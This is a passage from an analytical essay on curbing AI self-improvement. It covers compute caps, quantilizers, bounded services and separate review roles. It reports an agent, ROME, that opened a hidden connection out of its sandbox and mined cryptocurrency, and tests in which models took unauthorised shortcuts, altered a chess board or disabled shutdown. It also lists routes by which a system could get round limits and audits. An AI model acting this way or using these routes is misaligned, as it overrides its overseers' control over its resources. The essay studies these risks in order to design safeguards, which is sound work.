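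The second outcome looks difficult to reach when several companies have models of similar ability and open models follow within months, because one defector could break the agreement. AIs that did coordinate against self-improvement could still be out of control. Salib imagines them stopping human researchers as well, by corrupting data, adding bugs and producing misleading results.

### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

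*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes an AI system that diverted computing power nobody had told it to use. The team was training the system, called ROME, to write software and carry out other long tasks on a computer. During reinforcement learning, ROME used tools and ran code inside a *sandbox*, an environment meant to keep its actions from affecting other systems.

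Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach internal networks, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker, but the violations kept returning at irregular times in different training runs. The team then compared the times of the alerts with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic matched particular episodes in which the agent was running code, and it confirmed from the logs that the agent had started these actions itself.

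The AI agent ROME opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of the training chips to mine cryptocurrency. It wasn't asked to do either, and neither was needed for its tasks. The team calls the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools during reinforcement learning. The team doesn't identify a motive or say how much computing power the agent diverted.

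The agent was not improving itself. Mining took chips away from training, so if it affected ROME's abilities at all, it slowed their development. The case shows that an agent can use computing power for a purpose nobody chose and get past the limits meant to contain it. It is much weaker evidence that the agent was gathering resources for some further goal. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the incident with warnings about instrumental goals, and money is useful for many purposes. But the team doesn't describe ROME spending or planning to spend anything. An agent that had learned about mining from its training text and tried it during training might have behaved the same way.

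The team noticed the mining through network security, not through its training measurements. Secret self-improvement could be harder to spot, because mining produces distinctive outside traffic, while an unauthorised AI experiment on a company's own chips might look just like its normal work.

The researchers then tightened the restrictions on the model and changed its training, as Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports. They created tasks with hidden security hazards, along with examples of how to complete them safely.

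### Tests of resource-seeking and rule-breaking

Researchers have also looked for such behaviour in experiments, but it is hard to tell why a model breaks a rule. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of this research, notes that researchers often measure power-seeking by whether a model escapes human control or wins by illegitimate means. In one experiment, models playing chess against a much stronger program occasionally altered the board, especially after the researchers told them they couldn't win by normal play. In another, models working through mathematics problems sometimes disabled a command to shut down. Later analysis suggested that unclear instructions explained much of the shutdown result.

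In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning strengthens such tendencies. They used 16 versions of one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different points in its training. Each version answered 76 questions about situations such as avoiding shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour, and another AI model judged whether each answer contained the kind of reasoning the instrumental argument predicts.

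| Stage of training | Answers with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25% |
| After learning from preferred and rejected answers | 38% |
| Early in reinforcement learning (step 200) | 46% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 12% |

The last figure was not the highest, which suggests that reinforcement learning did not steadily strengthen these tendencies. The figure for a larger model from the same family also fell, from 36 percent at the start to 22 percent at the end. The exact percentages are uncertain because two AI judges agreed on only 55 percent of the answers at the peak. The test also measured what the model wrote, not what it did with tools. The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a computer could check, so the results may not apply to agents like ROME that learn through long tasks.

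*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured the actions of ten models on seven realistic office and computing tasks, each with an approved method and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a model had to submit a training job before a deadline, and could get the chips it needed by using an account that nobody had assigned to it. In another, it could cover a shortage in its cloud budget by taking another team's credits without approval. Each model did each task three times under each of eight sets of conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs.

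The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of these. They took the shortcut in about 17 percent of their runs, compared with about 2 percent for the other eight models. Some of the 86 runs broke no rule, because two of the eight conditions allowed the shortcut. The experiment didn't establish whether the models were following a strategy or just taking the easiest way to finish.

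Blocking the approved method raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, or 33 extra cases in 210 runs, while telling the models that success was critical made little difference. A company could create a similar conflict if it limited its AI researchers' computing power but still expected the same results from them. To avoid this, it would have to give them less ambitious goals or let them report that they couldn't finish.

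## Reserving most capacity for goals set by people

One way to weaken the self-improvement loop would be to require a developer to use at least a fixed majority of its computing capacity, say 90 percent, for tasks that people set. The developer could use no more than the other 10 percent to make its AI systems more capable or more efficient. Most of the benefit from any efficiency gain would then go to the people the systems work for. If software became ten times as efficient, customers would get ten times as much work from the same chips.

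Nobody seems to have turned this idea into a detailed rule for AI companies. If a 10 percent limit applied to a yearly average, a company could put its whole capacity into self-improvement for 36 days and still comply. If it applied to the number of chips, the company could give its researchers the newest ones. A tenth of the chips, each five times as fast as the rest, would supply 36 percent of the operations. The rule would also have to cover chips left idle at night, when customers send fewer requests, because a company whose researchers are short of computing would be reluctant to leave them unused.

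### A budget for a single task

An early proposal on an online forum applied a similar idea to one task at a time. Suppose a program can improve other programs, and someone tells it to make a chess program as good as possible. It may improve itself first, and nobody can predict how long that will take. The proposal was to fix the total amount of computation in advance. The program gets 10,000 processor cycles to write a plan for dividing 10 million cycles between improving itself and improving the chess program. It then stops until someone approves the plan.

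For example, an AI system with 10 million cycles might propose to spend 2 million on improving itself and expect to work 1.5 times as fast afterwards. The remaining 8 million cycles would do as much as 12 million would have done before, so the plan is worth approving. If the system instead asked for 9 million cycles to become five times as fast, the last million would do the work of only 5 million, and a reviewer could reject the plan using simple arithmetic.

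Because the decision is simple, even a less capable program could check it. The checker could also look for cheating, such as the system having another computer do part of the work and treating the answer as data. The author conceded that this wouldn't suit open-ended jobs, such as running the planet on humanity's behalf. A reader objected that a system with an open-ended goal would still have a reason to get around its budget, for instance by building a successor on another computer or persuading people to change their minds.

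Each budget in the forum proposal expires when the task ends, but a company's capacity is ongoing, and a permanent 10 percent share of it allows more self-improvement every time efficiency rises.

### What a fixed share does to the growth equation

Adding the self-improvement share, *s*, to the growth equation gives a rough idea of how much a cap would help. Tadepalli's model has no such share, and he leaves the division of compute among its uses to future research, so the calculation below is new. It assumes that AI does all the research, the stock of chips is fixed, and experiments never run short.

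Research effort is then the stock of chips multiplied by their efficiency *ν* and by the share *s*. Putting this into the equation gives

growth rate of *ν* ∝ *s*<sup>*λ*</sup>*ν*<sup>*λ*(1−1/*r*)</sup>.

As before, *r* is the returns to research, and *λ* falls as researchers duplicate more of each other's work. Cutting *s* from 100 percent to 10 percent makes progress 10 times slower if *λ* is 1, but only about 3.2 times slower if *λ* is 0.5, because much of the lost work would have been duplication.

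However, the cap doesn't change *r*, which determines whether growth speeds up or fades. It stretches the whole timetable by the same factor, so a loop that would have accelerated without the cap still accelerates with it. The table shows a company that could double its efficiency in the first month by using all its capacity for research, assuming *λ* = 1. For *r*, 1.2 is Davidson and Houlden's central estimate and 1.07 is Tadepalli's.

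| Returns to research, *r* | Ten doublings without a cap | Ten doublings with a 10 percent cap | Share that would hold the pace constant after a hundredfold gain, starting from 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 months | 2.8 years | 1% |
| 1.2 | 6.3 months | 5.2 years | 4.6% |
| 1.07 | 8.2 months | 6.9 years | 7.4% |
| 0.8 | 2.1 years | 20.5 years | 32% |

Efficiency gains also erode the cap. After a tenfold gain, 10 percent of the company's capacity does as much research as all of it did before. Progress is still slower than it would have been at the start without a cap, because the company has used up the easier ideas. At *r* = 2, the capped company reaches that uncapped starting speed after a hundredfold gain. At *r* = 1.2, it would need a millionfold gain and might reach the limits of software first. A fixed percentage cap therefore protects least when returns to research are high,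 which is when an explosion would be fastest.

To hold the pace constant, a regulator would have to change the share in proportion to *ν*<sup>−(1−1/*r*)</sup>. At *r* = 2, the regulator would have to lower the share from 10 percent to 1 percent after a hundredfold gain in efficiency. At *r* = 0.8, progress slows by itself, and the regulator could let the share rise to 32 percent after the same gain. But the regulator would need to know both *ν* and *r*, and current estimates don't show whether *r* is above or below 1.

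A regulator who didn't know *r* could instead hold the amount of research constant by cutting the share tenfold for every tenfold gain in efficiency. After a hundredfold gain, the share would be 0.1 percent. Progress would then slow whatever the value of *r*, because new ideas would get harder to find while the amount of research stayed the same. The rule would then be an absolute limit on research rather than a limit on its share of capacity.

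The cap would last longer if research depended on experiments the size of the latest models, because efficiency gains wouldn't let the company run more of those on its 10 percent share.

A cap would also slow research less today than under full automation, because a company would still have its human researchers. If the company spends two-thirds of its research budget on compute, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1, a tenfold cut in research compute would reduce research effort about 4.6-fold.

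### More chips, and rivals without a cap

In practice, the stock of chips grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Under a 10 percent cap, OpenAI could have used the equivalent of 174,000 H100s for self-improvement at the end of 2025, which is more than its entire stock two years earlier. If its software also became three times as efficient each year, those chips could have done about 15 times as much work as all of its chips at the end of 2023.

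Serving customers helps pay for this growth. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. The company has committed to spending at least $542 billion on future compute and infrastructure. A rule that sent 90 percent of capacity to paying customers would slow improvements in software, but it might give the company more money for chips.

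If only one company accepted the cap, it would fall far behind. Suppose a rival has the same number of chips but puts half its capacity into research, and both start where the company in the table did, with *r* = 2. The rival becomes a thousand times as efficient in less than seven months, while the capped company becomes only 1.5 times as efficient. At *r* = 1.07, the rival needs about 16 months for the same gain, and the capped company improves about threefold in that time. The capped company could copy the rival's methods, but only as quickly as it could discover them.

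Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's stock-market filing that Anthropic won't slow development on its own and thinks the whole industry would have to slow down together.

Applying the same cap to every company would prevent this kind of defeat, but companies with more chips would keep their advantage. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI had the equivalent of 615,000 H100s at the end of 2025. A 10 percent cap on both SpaceXAI and OpenAI would have slowed the race, but OpenAI would still have had 2.8 times as much compute for self-improvement.

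### How developers divide their compute now

No developer with public figures is close to a 10 percent share. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of spending on compute for research and development (including training) and for serving customers.

| Developer and period | Research and development | Serving customers | Share for research and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
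| OpenAI, 2025 | – | – | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The figures for the two Chinese companies come from documents they published when they sold shares to the public, and the rest are less certain. Epoch AI worked out Anthropic's serving costs from a press report of its profit margin and calls the Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative. For OpenAI in 2024, Epoch AI relied on investor documents that included projections for the last quarter. Those figures also leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, so customers used a larger share of the computing devoted to OpenAI's models than the table suggests.

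Research and development is broader than self-improvement, since it includes safety work and unsuccessful research. But most of it is meant to produce better models, so a 10 percent cap on self-improvement would force every company in the table to move most of its research compute to other uses.

OpenAI has moved in that direction without a rule requiring it. The share of its compute used for research fell from about three-quarters to about half in a year, but its total compute roughly quadrupled, so its research compute probably still more than doubled. Anthropic seems to have moved the other way, with serving customers falling from about 40 percent of its compute spending in 2025 to less than a third of a much larger total in the first half of 2026.

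The use of compute within research is changing much faster. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported in July that the share of the company's research compute devoted to internal coding inference (running coding models for its own staff) had grown 100-fold in six months, doubling about every four weeks. Because the share can't exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less, and it can't keep growing at that rate. If it had reached 10 percent, for example, it would reach 100 percent in three more months.

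OpenAI cautions that these figures alone don't measure research progress. They do show that a limit on research as a whole could miss an important change, because a company could keep research at half its capacity while AI systems took over more and more of that work. A regulator worried about the loop would want to know both how much compute goes to research and how much of that compute runs AI researchers.

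### What counts as a goal set by people

Read literally, the rule would allow almost everything that AI companies now do. People at OpenAI and Anthropic set the goals of their research, and one of those goals is self-improvement. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, it reported that the model scored 16.2 points higher than its previous model on tests that measure "progress towards recursive self-improvement". Mowshowitz thinks that the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have its models improve their successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A developer could use all its capacity for self-improvement and still comply with the wording of the rule, because people had set that goal.

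The rule therefore has to classify work by what it does, regardless of who asked for it. That works for a training run that produces the next model, but many jobs both serve customers and improve the system.

GPT-5.6 Sol's work on its own running costs is one of them. It let OpenAI serve more customers with the same chips, but it was also self-improvement by any ordinary definition. The amount of compute used for such work doesn't show how important it is. If optimising the software took 0.1 percent of a company's capacity for a month and cut the compute needed to serve customers by 20 percent, and serving used half of all capacity, it would free 10 percent of capacity in every later month. A cap on self-improvement would mainly restrict how the company used the freed capacity, most of which would have to go to customers, and would hardly restrict the optimisation itself.

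Customers' requests can also produce training data. If the terms of service allow it, the developer can train the next model on sessions in which a coding agent fixed a customer's bug and the program then passed its tests. In the earlier reinforcement-learning example, half the compute went to generating practice attempts and half to adjusting the model's weights. If customers' sessions replaced all the practice attempts, the same capped share of compute could support twice as many rounds of training. Real requests wouldn't replace all of them, since many have no reliable test of success, but the reserved 90 percent would still contribute to self-improvement.

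Some customers develop AI themselves. If one company used another's model to write training code, the seller would count the work as serving a customer, although the buyer was using it for AI research. Two companies with 10 percent caps on research could get around them by selling each other the use of their models as AI researchers. To prevent this, a regulator would have to count the computing a company buys as well as the computing it runs, and ask customers what they use it for.

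A 10 percent cap could either include safety research or exempt it, and both choices cause problems. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of July, which is about 4 percent of its total compute if research uses two-thirds of the total. Including safety work in the cap would make it compete with research that the company expects to earn money from, and managers might cut it first. Exempting it would give them a reason to label other research as safety work. Much of this research would be hard to classify honestly, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

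A narrow definition of self-improvement would be easy to evade, but a broad one would cover much of a company's ordinary engineering. A broad definition with a higher limit, perhaps 25 or 30 percent, may work best, since a company would have less to gain from arguing over whether each job counts. Under the growth equation, raising the limit from 10 to 30 percent would make self-improvement up to three times as fast.

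### Whether outsiders could check

An auditor would need a full record of what a company's chips are doing. Forlini reports that Anthropic uses its own software to assign jobs to different kinds of chips across several cloud providers, so Anthropic probably has such a record. No single supplier could produce the same one, because Anthropic rents computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX and has begun to arrange data centres of its own.

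Suppliers could still check part of the company's account. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that suppliers might learn how its business runs and how much computing it needs. A supplier could probably recognise a large training run, in which thousands of chips exchange data constantly. Telling an AI agent doing research from a customer's agent writing software would be much harder, since both run the same model and produce the same kind of output.

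Small diversions would be even harder to find. Chips run well below their peak speed during training, by an amount that varies from job to job, so an auditor who knew how many chips a job had used could only roughly estimate how much work they had done. If an AI agent secretly took 1 percent of capacity, the loss could easily fall within the margin of error. To find it, an auditor would have to compare the scheduling records with each job's own records and results. METR's review at Anthropic shows that such inspections are possible, but not that the public would see the findings.

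A company may not keep a public promise to reserve a share of its compute, as reportedly happened at OpenAI. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to the problem over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

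The pledge could have meant a fifth of the 2023 chips for all four years, or the computing those chips could do in one year, spread over four. It was also tied to the compute OpenAI had at one date, so it shrank as a share of the company's capacity as that capacity grew. A fifth of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2023 is about 21,000, which was 5 percent of its stock a year later and little more than 1 percent at the end of 2025. The pledge may have included chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would raise these figures.

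A cap on self-improvement would require a company to give up far more than that pledge would have. If OpenAI now spends half its compute on research and development, and nearly all of that is self-improvement, a cap of 10 percent of total compute would mean moving about four-fifths of its research compute to other work. Without outside checks, a company under pressure from rivals would be unlikely to keep to such a limit for long.

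### More time, and a number to watch

Even an imperfect cap could give people time to respond. In the example with *r* = 2, an uncapped company becomes a thousand times as efficient in 3.3 months, which is less time than most governments need to pass a law. With a 10 percent cap, the same gain takes 33 months. The first five doublings take about 28 of those months, and the last five take only five months. Governments would have to act early in the delay, because most of it would be over by the time the acceleration was obvious.

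If tests showed higher returns to research than expected, a regulator could lower the share from 10 percent to 1 percent. At *λ* = 1, everything that remained would then take ten times as long. The regulator could do this within days if companies had already classified their work and set up records to track it. Without those preparations, it would first have to settle disputes about definitions, possibly while progress was already accelerating.

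The records would be useful even if the cap were too loose. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the fraction of research and development spending that goes to running AI researchers, and they ask companies to publish detailed figures over time. With those figures, economists could measure how fast total research effort is growing, weighting the growth of each input (staff, experiments and AI researchers) by its share of spending. They could then better estimate *r*, which a regulator would need to decide how quickly to lower the cap.

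## Bounded tasks, separate roles and other limits built into a system

A cap on the self-improvement share would restrict how a company uses its chips without changing its AI systems. Designers could also build limits into the systems themselves through the tasks they assign, the training objectives they choose and the permissions they grant. Most of these ideas are older than today's AI agents.

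### Bounded services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes thinking of advanced AI as a large collection of services rather than a single agent with goals of its own. Each service does a limited task with limited time, information and computing. A translation service, for instance, takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. It might need deep knowledge of law or chemistry to translate well, but it has no use for more computing power once the task is done. The work of improving AI is also divided among services. Some design new services, others train or test them, and people decide what to develop.

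Drexler's design would remove much of a system's reason to divert capacity to itself, because the instrumental-goals argument applies mainly to lasting goals. But the design wouldn't stop the self-improvement loop. Drexler expects such services to speed up AI research, perhaps dramatically, and a company that owned them could still gain a decisive advantage. He also warns that the services could help bad actors and make it easier to build the self-directed agents he wants to avoid.

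Rising efficiency loosens limits on how much computing a system may use. If a design service may use 1,000 chip-hours per job, a tenfold gain lets it do what used to take 10,000, so people would have to keep cutting its budget to keep the limit equally strict. Cheaper computing also weakens one of Drexler's reasons for expecting services to stay narrow. He argues that developers who have to economise will leave out abilities that a task doesn't need, just as a racing car has no room for passengers. If a general model costs almost nothing to run, developers save little by building a separate model for translation.

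Richard Ngo's *Comments on CAIS* (2019) argues that integrated agents would outcompete Drexler's "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS). Many tasks don't divide into parts that people can specify. To write his critique, for example, Ngo had to keep his impression of Drexler's whole theory in mind, and he doesn't see how separate services could share that work. Different jobs also draw on the same abilities, so it is more efficient to put those abilities in one system. Something also has to combine the services, and an overseer that could apply them to any long project would need the broad knowledge and long-range plans that Drexler hoped to avoid.

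Evidence from the agents of 2026 supports Ngo on specialisation. In *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (2026), a general model with 7 billion weights typically beat a chemistry model twice its size and a cosmology model in every field tested. Dividing a task among several agents often fails too. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, holding tools and computing budgets equal. Team results ranged from 81 percent better than a single agent's, on financial analysis that divides easily into parts, to 70 percent worse, on planning in which each step depends on the one before. Adding agents tended to make results worse where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time, and more tasks will pass that point as models improve.

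Some earlier studies made teams of agents look better than they were by comparing them with one attempt by one agent. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reviewed nine studies and found that teams scored about 4 percentage points lower, on average, than a single model given several attempts or a similar budget. In one study, a debate among five agents raised accuracy from 67.0 to 71.5 percent, but taking the majority of their answers before the debate gave 74.7 percent.

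Teams of agents can still save money. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a team built from a model with 8 billion weights matched a single model four times as large on a test of general assistant tasks, but only when the agent coordinating the team reasoned before acting. *OptAgent* (2026) tested 25 pairings of coordinating and specialist models for running buildings, and performance depended mainly on the coordinator. Both results fit Ngo's suspicion that much of the ability, and therefore much of the risk, would end up in the overseer.

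But most of this evidence is about splitting a task among agents, and a company can bound a task without splitting it. For example, it can give one general agent a single project with a fixed budget, a deadline and few permissions. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler says that today's task-focused agents support his view.

Narrow permissions can greatly reduce the number of tasks agents complete, though. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on 729 tasks in business software. The models completed 33 to 39 percent of the tasks when they could use only a list of ready-made operations, and 73 to 79 percent when they could write and run their own code. The restricted agents did far better on a platform with seven general operations than on one with 83 narrow ones, so the list probably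 left out steps they needed. A company in a race would be tempted to let its agents run code freely and rely on budgets to contain them.

### Charging a system for compute and power

Designers could also give a system points for good results and subtract points for each unit of compute it used. The system would then stop when more computing would lose it more points than it gained. This could prevent the endless checking in Bostrom's paper-clip example, and it would discourage a system from taking chips it didn't need.

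The trouble is that a charge on raw compute weakens as each unit does more. Suppose a system pays *p* points per unit of compute, and each unit does *e* units of useful work. If it does *w* units of work worth *V*(*w*) points, its score is

*V*(*w*) − (*p*/*e*)*w*.

When efficiency *e* rises tenfold, the compute penalty for the same work falls by nine-tenths. Suppose a system loses one point for each unit of compute it uses, and retraining part of itself would take 50 units and gain it 20 points on its current task. Retraining isn't worthwhile, because it would leave the system 30 points worse off. After a tenfold efficiency gain, retraining takes 5 units and leaves the system 15 points better off.

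The charge even gives the system a reason to become more efficient. If a job needs 1,000 units of compute, at one point per unit, the system could spend 100 units making its software 1.25 times as efficient and then finish the job with 800, which saves 100 points. Designers could avoid this by charging for work instead of operations, which means raising the charge per unit 1.25-fold after the improvement. The total charge would then be 100 + 800 × 1.25, or 1,100 points, compared with 1,000 if the system left its software alone. But the designers would have to measure every efficiency gain, including any that the system didn't report.

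A penalty for gaining power would be based on the chips, accounts and permissions a system acquired. It would discourage the system from taking another team's cloud credits, but not from learning to do ten times as much with the chips it already had. Penalizing every capability the system gained would cover that case, but capabilities are much harder to measure.

A critic in an online discussion of such penalties pointed out that a system might also hand the work to another program whose computing the penalty didn't count. The reply was to run the system in a closed environment and count every operation inside it. That works only while the environment stays closed, and ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency, opened a hidden connection out of its sandbox.

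### Choosing at random among the better actions

Penalties work best against harms that designers foresee. To limit harms they don't foresee, Jessica Taylor designed the *quantilizer*, a system that doesn't always take the action with the highest score. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market. If its score counts only money, the highest-scoring action might be one that also crashes the market.

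A quantilizer starts from a trusted source of actions, such as the plans that human engineers would propose. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction, *q*. No plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the trusted source, so the expected harm can rise by at most the same factor.

Suppose engineers propose 10,000 plans for using a data centre. One plan would secretly take over other customers' chips, and it gets the highest score because the scoring doesn't count this harm. The other plans' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100.

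| How the system chooses | Average score of the harmless plans it picks from | Chance of picking the harmful plan |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best plan | – | 100% |
| At random from the top 1 percent | 99.5 | 1% |
| At random from the top 10 percent | 95 | 0.1% |
| At random from all plans | 50 | 0.01% |

Picking from the top tenth of plans instead of taking the best one lowers performance only slightly and makes the harmful plan a thousand times less likely. But a more efficient system makes more choices. At 100 choices a day, a 0.1 percent risk per choice adds up to about a 10 percent chance of harm each day. If efficiency rises tenfold and the system makes 1,000 choices a day, the chance is 63 percent.

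Harm that takes several steps is another problem. If a harmful project needs ten steps, and each ranks in the top tenth of its alternatives, quantilizing each step separately can make the whole sequence 10<sup>10</sup> times as likely as it was in the trusted source. Quantilizing whole plans limits the increase to a factor of ten. But a random ten-step plan mixes good steps with bad ones, so the top tenth of plans would average only about 66 points per step, compared with 95 when each step is quantilized separately.

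*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a limit on how much a quantilizing agent can lose when its reward signal is sometimes wrong. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, raises three problems with quantilizers. It isn't clear where a trusted source of actions would come from. Shrinking *q* seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. And a quantilizer has no particular reason to make its successor a quantilizer, so one round of self-improvement could remove the safeguard.

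If engineers almost never proposed building a successor, a quantilizer that imitated them would rarely propose it either. At an AI company, however, building successors is the engineers' job, so the trusted source would contain many such plans. Drawing evenly from every possible plan would be no safer if most high-scoring plans began by acquiring more chips. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers that draw evenly from their options, among other decision rules.

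### Removing the reason to self-improve

A system whose goals reach beyond its current task may still gain from getting around any of these limits. Yudkowsky, in *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement*, a 2016 page on the reference site Arbital, argues that designers therefore need to remove the incentive to do so. Suppose a company stops its AI researcher from editing its own code. If greater ability would still help with its goal, the system could write a separate program that did its work better, persuade an engineer to make the change, or slip an improvement into its successor's training data. Even if the company blocked all three routes, it could miss another. Yudkowsky thinks it unwise to rely only on a safety measure that the system has reason to defeat.

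Greater efficiency weakens such blocks. If one workaround in 10,000 succeeds and a system can examine 100 a day, finding one that works takes about 100 days on average. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, it takes about ten days. A system with no reason to improve itself wouldn't look for workarounds, however much spare capacity it had.

Nobody has shown how to remove the incentive to self-improve. It follows from having a long-term goal and understanding that greater ability would help, so engineers can't delete it like a separate part of the system. Training a system to place no value on self-improvement would require a definition that covers rewritten kernels, saved notes and work handed to a better program, without ruling out ordinary engineering. Developers also couldn't easily confirm that the training had worked, because they can't read a model's goals from its weights. A model might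 behave well in a test only because self-improvement wouldn't have helped it there.

Limiting a system to giving advice doesn't solve the problem either. *Tools want to become agents* considers a system asked for the best plan that its owner's resources allow. The system is one of those resources and may be more useful than anything else the owner has, so the best plan could be to improve the system and put it in charge.

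Drexler thinks AI systems may have few long-term drives to remove. Developers train models to perform tasks, not to survive, so in his view long-term drives depend on how people design and use a system. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that most models rarely took shortcuts, which is consistent with this view. But they tested models on single tasks, and self-improvement helps mainly over long projects.

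### Separate roles and approval of each generation

In what Drexler calls an *open agency*, some AI systems propose competing plans and others criticise them. People choose a plan, and further systems carry it out in bounded steps while monitors look for problems. People would therefore not have to trust any one system. In AI research, a system that proposed a new training method would have no power to approve, test or deploy it, and people would approve each new generation of models before it helped to build the next.

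OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol several of these roles at once when the model designed, tested and trained its own new draft model. If the roles had been separate, GPT-5.6 Sol could have proposed the change, but a different system would have run the tests, and neither could have installed the result. A flawed or self-serving change would then have had to pass several checks.

How much that helps depends on whether the reviewers make different mistakes. If each misses 10 percent of harmful changes, and their mistakes are independent, three reviewers together miss 0.1 percent. But if all reviewers miss the same 5 percent of harmful changes, adding more like them can't bring the combined rate below 5 percent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that copies of one model under different role names don't automatically provide independent evidence. Copies could also cooperate, as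 OpenAI's 1,200 agents did through a makeshift message board. Drexler would use differently trained systems with opposing tasks and restrict their communication.

Checks do catch ordinary mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents working independently amplified errors about 17-fold, compared with about 4-fold when a central agent checked their work. But separating roles can keep a system from getting information it needs. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), the planning agent never saw the technical descriptions of the tools that a database agent used. By the stricter of the study's measures, the database agent carried out as issued only 25 percent of the planner's orders to change records, while the researchers had required 90 percent. In these customer-service tests, a single agent did better at every level of capability and cost much less.

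Efficiency gains strain human reviewers the most. Suppose engineers can review 50 changes a week, and AI systems propose 50. After a tenfold efficiency gain, the systems propose 500. The engineers could let the backlog grow by 450 changes a week, spend a tenth as long on each change, or check one in ten at random, which would give each harmful change a 90 percent chance of escaping review. They could also hand most of the reviewing to AI systems, which would speed up at the same rate as the systems proposing changes. Safety would then depend mainly on how independent the AI reviewers were of the proposing systems.

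People could keep up more easily if they approved each new generation of the system instead of each individual change. If training takes twelve weeks and approval takes four, a new generation arrives every sixteen weeks. If training shrinks to one week, a new generation arrives every five. Faster training can't bring the interval below four weeks, so approval sets a minimum for what Ord calls generation time. By his theorem, progress could then be very fast but couldn't become infinite by a definite date. But each generation might bring a larger change than the last, and four weeks of testing might stop being enough.

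Ngo expects competition to push people out of such roles. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice, a company has little reason to keep paying the executive. Drexler replies that human oversight doesn't have to slow research. People can set goals and watch for danger from outside the research loop, because a new algorithm has no direct effect on the world until someone applies it. That assumption is less reliable for recent agents. ROME, for example, mined cryptocurrency during training, before anyone had approved it for use. People would therefore have to control what agents can access during research, as well as which models a company releases.

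### What each design depends on

| Design | What has to be true | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded services | Tasks stay limited, and the system that combines them has no open-ended goal | Tests on recent models measure performance and cost, not whether bounds prevent self-improvement |
| Charges for compute or power | Designers can count all the resources used and adjust the charge as efficiency rises | OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to take a more direct path through tasks, which shows that training can save compute but not that it discourages self-improvement |
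| Quantilizers | Harmful actions are rare in the trusted source, and successors keep the rule | Mathematical limits for idealised agents |
| No incentive to self-improve | Someone finds a way to remove the incentive and confirm that it is gone | No established method to test |
| Separate roles | Checkers make different mistakes, and people have time to decide | Kim and colleagues found that central checks reduce accidental errors, but didn't test deliberate evasion |

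Bounded tasks and separate roles are the most practical limits for now, because companies can impose them through budgets and permissions without changing a model's goals. They would be better at stopping a system from taking capacity for itself than at stopping its owners from seeking a decisive advantage, since the owners would set the tasks and approve each generation of the system.

A company could test these limits by giving an agent a long project on which improving its own software would save time, while forbidding it to do so. Researchers could vary the agent's budget and permissions and count how often it broke the rule. Repeating the test after each large efficiency gain would show whether limits that worked for one generation of agents still worked for the next.

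## Limits on total computing and on the pace of progress

Limits built into an AI system don't stop its owners from using it to seek a decisive advantage. Governments could also restrain the owners by capping the computing used for any one system, or by limiting how capable AI may become and how quickly.

### Caps on computing

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, proposes two caps on computing in *How to not build AGI*, part of Keep the Future Human. The first would limit the total computing behind any AI output, including the model's training, to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The second would limit any AI system's speed to 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, the peak speed of about 100,000 H100 chips. Aguirre counts connected models and the software around them as one system, so a company could not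 avoid the speed limit by running a team of AI researchers as separate programs that work together.

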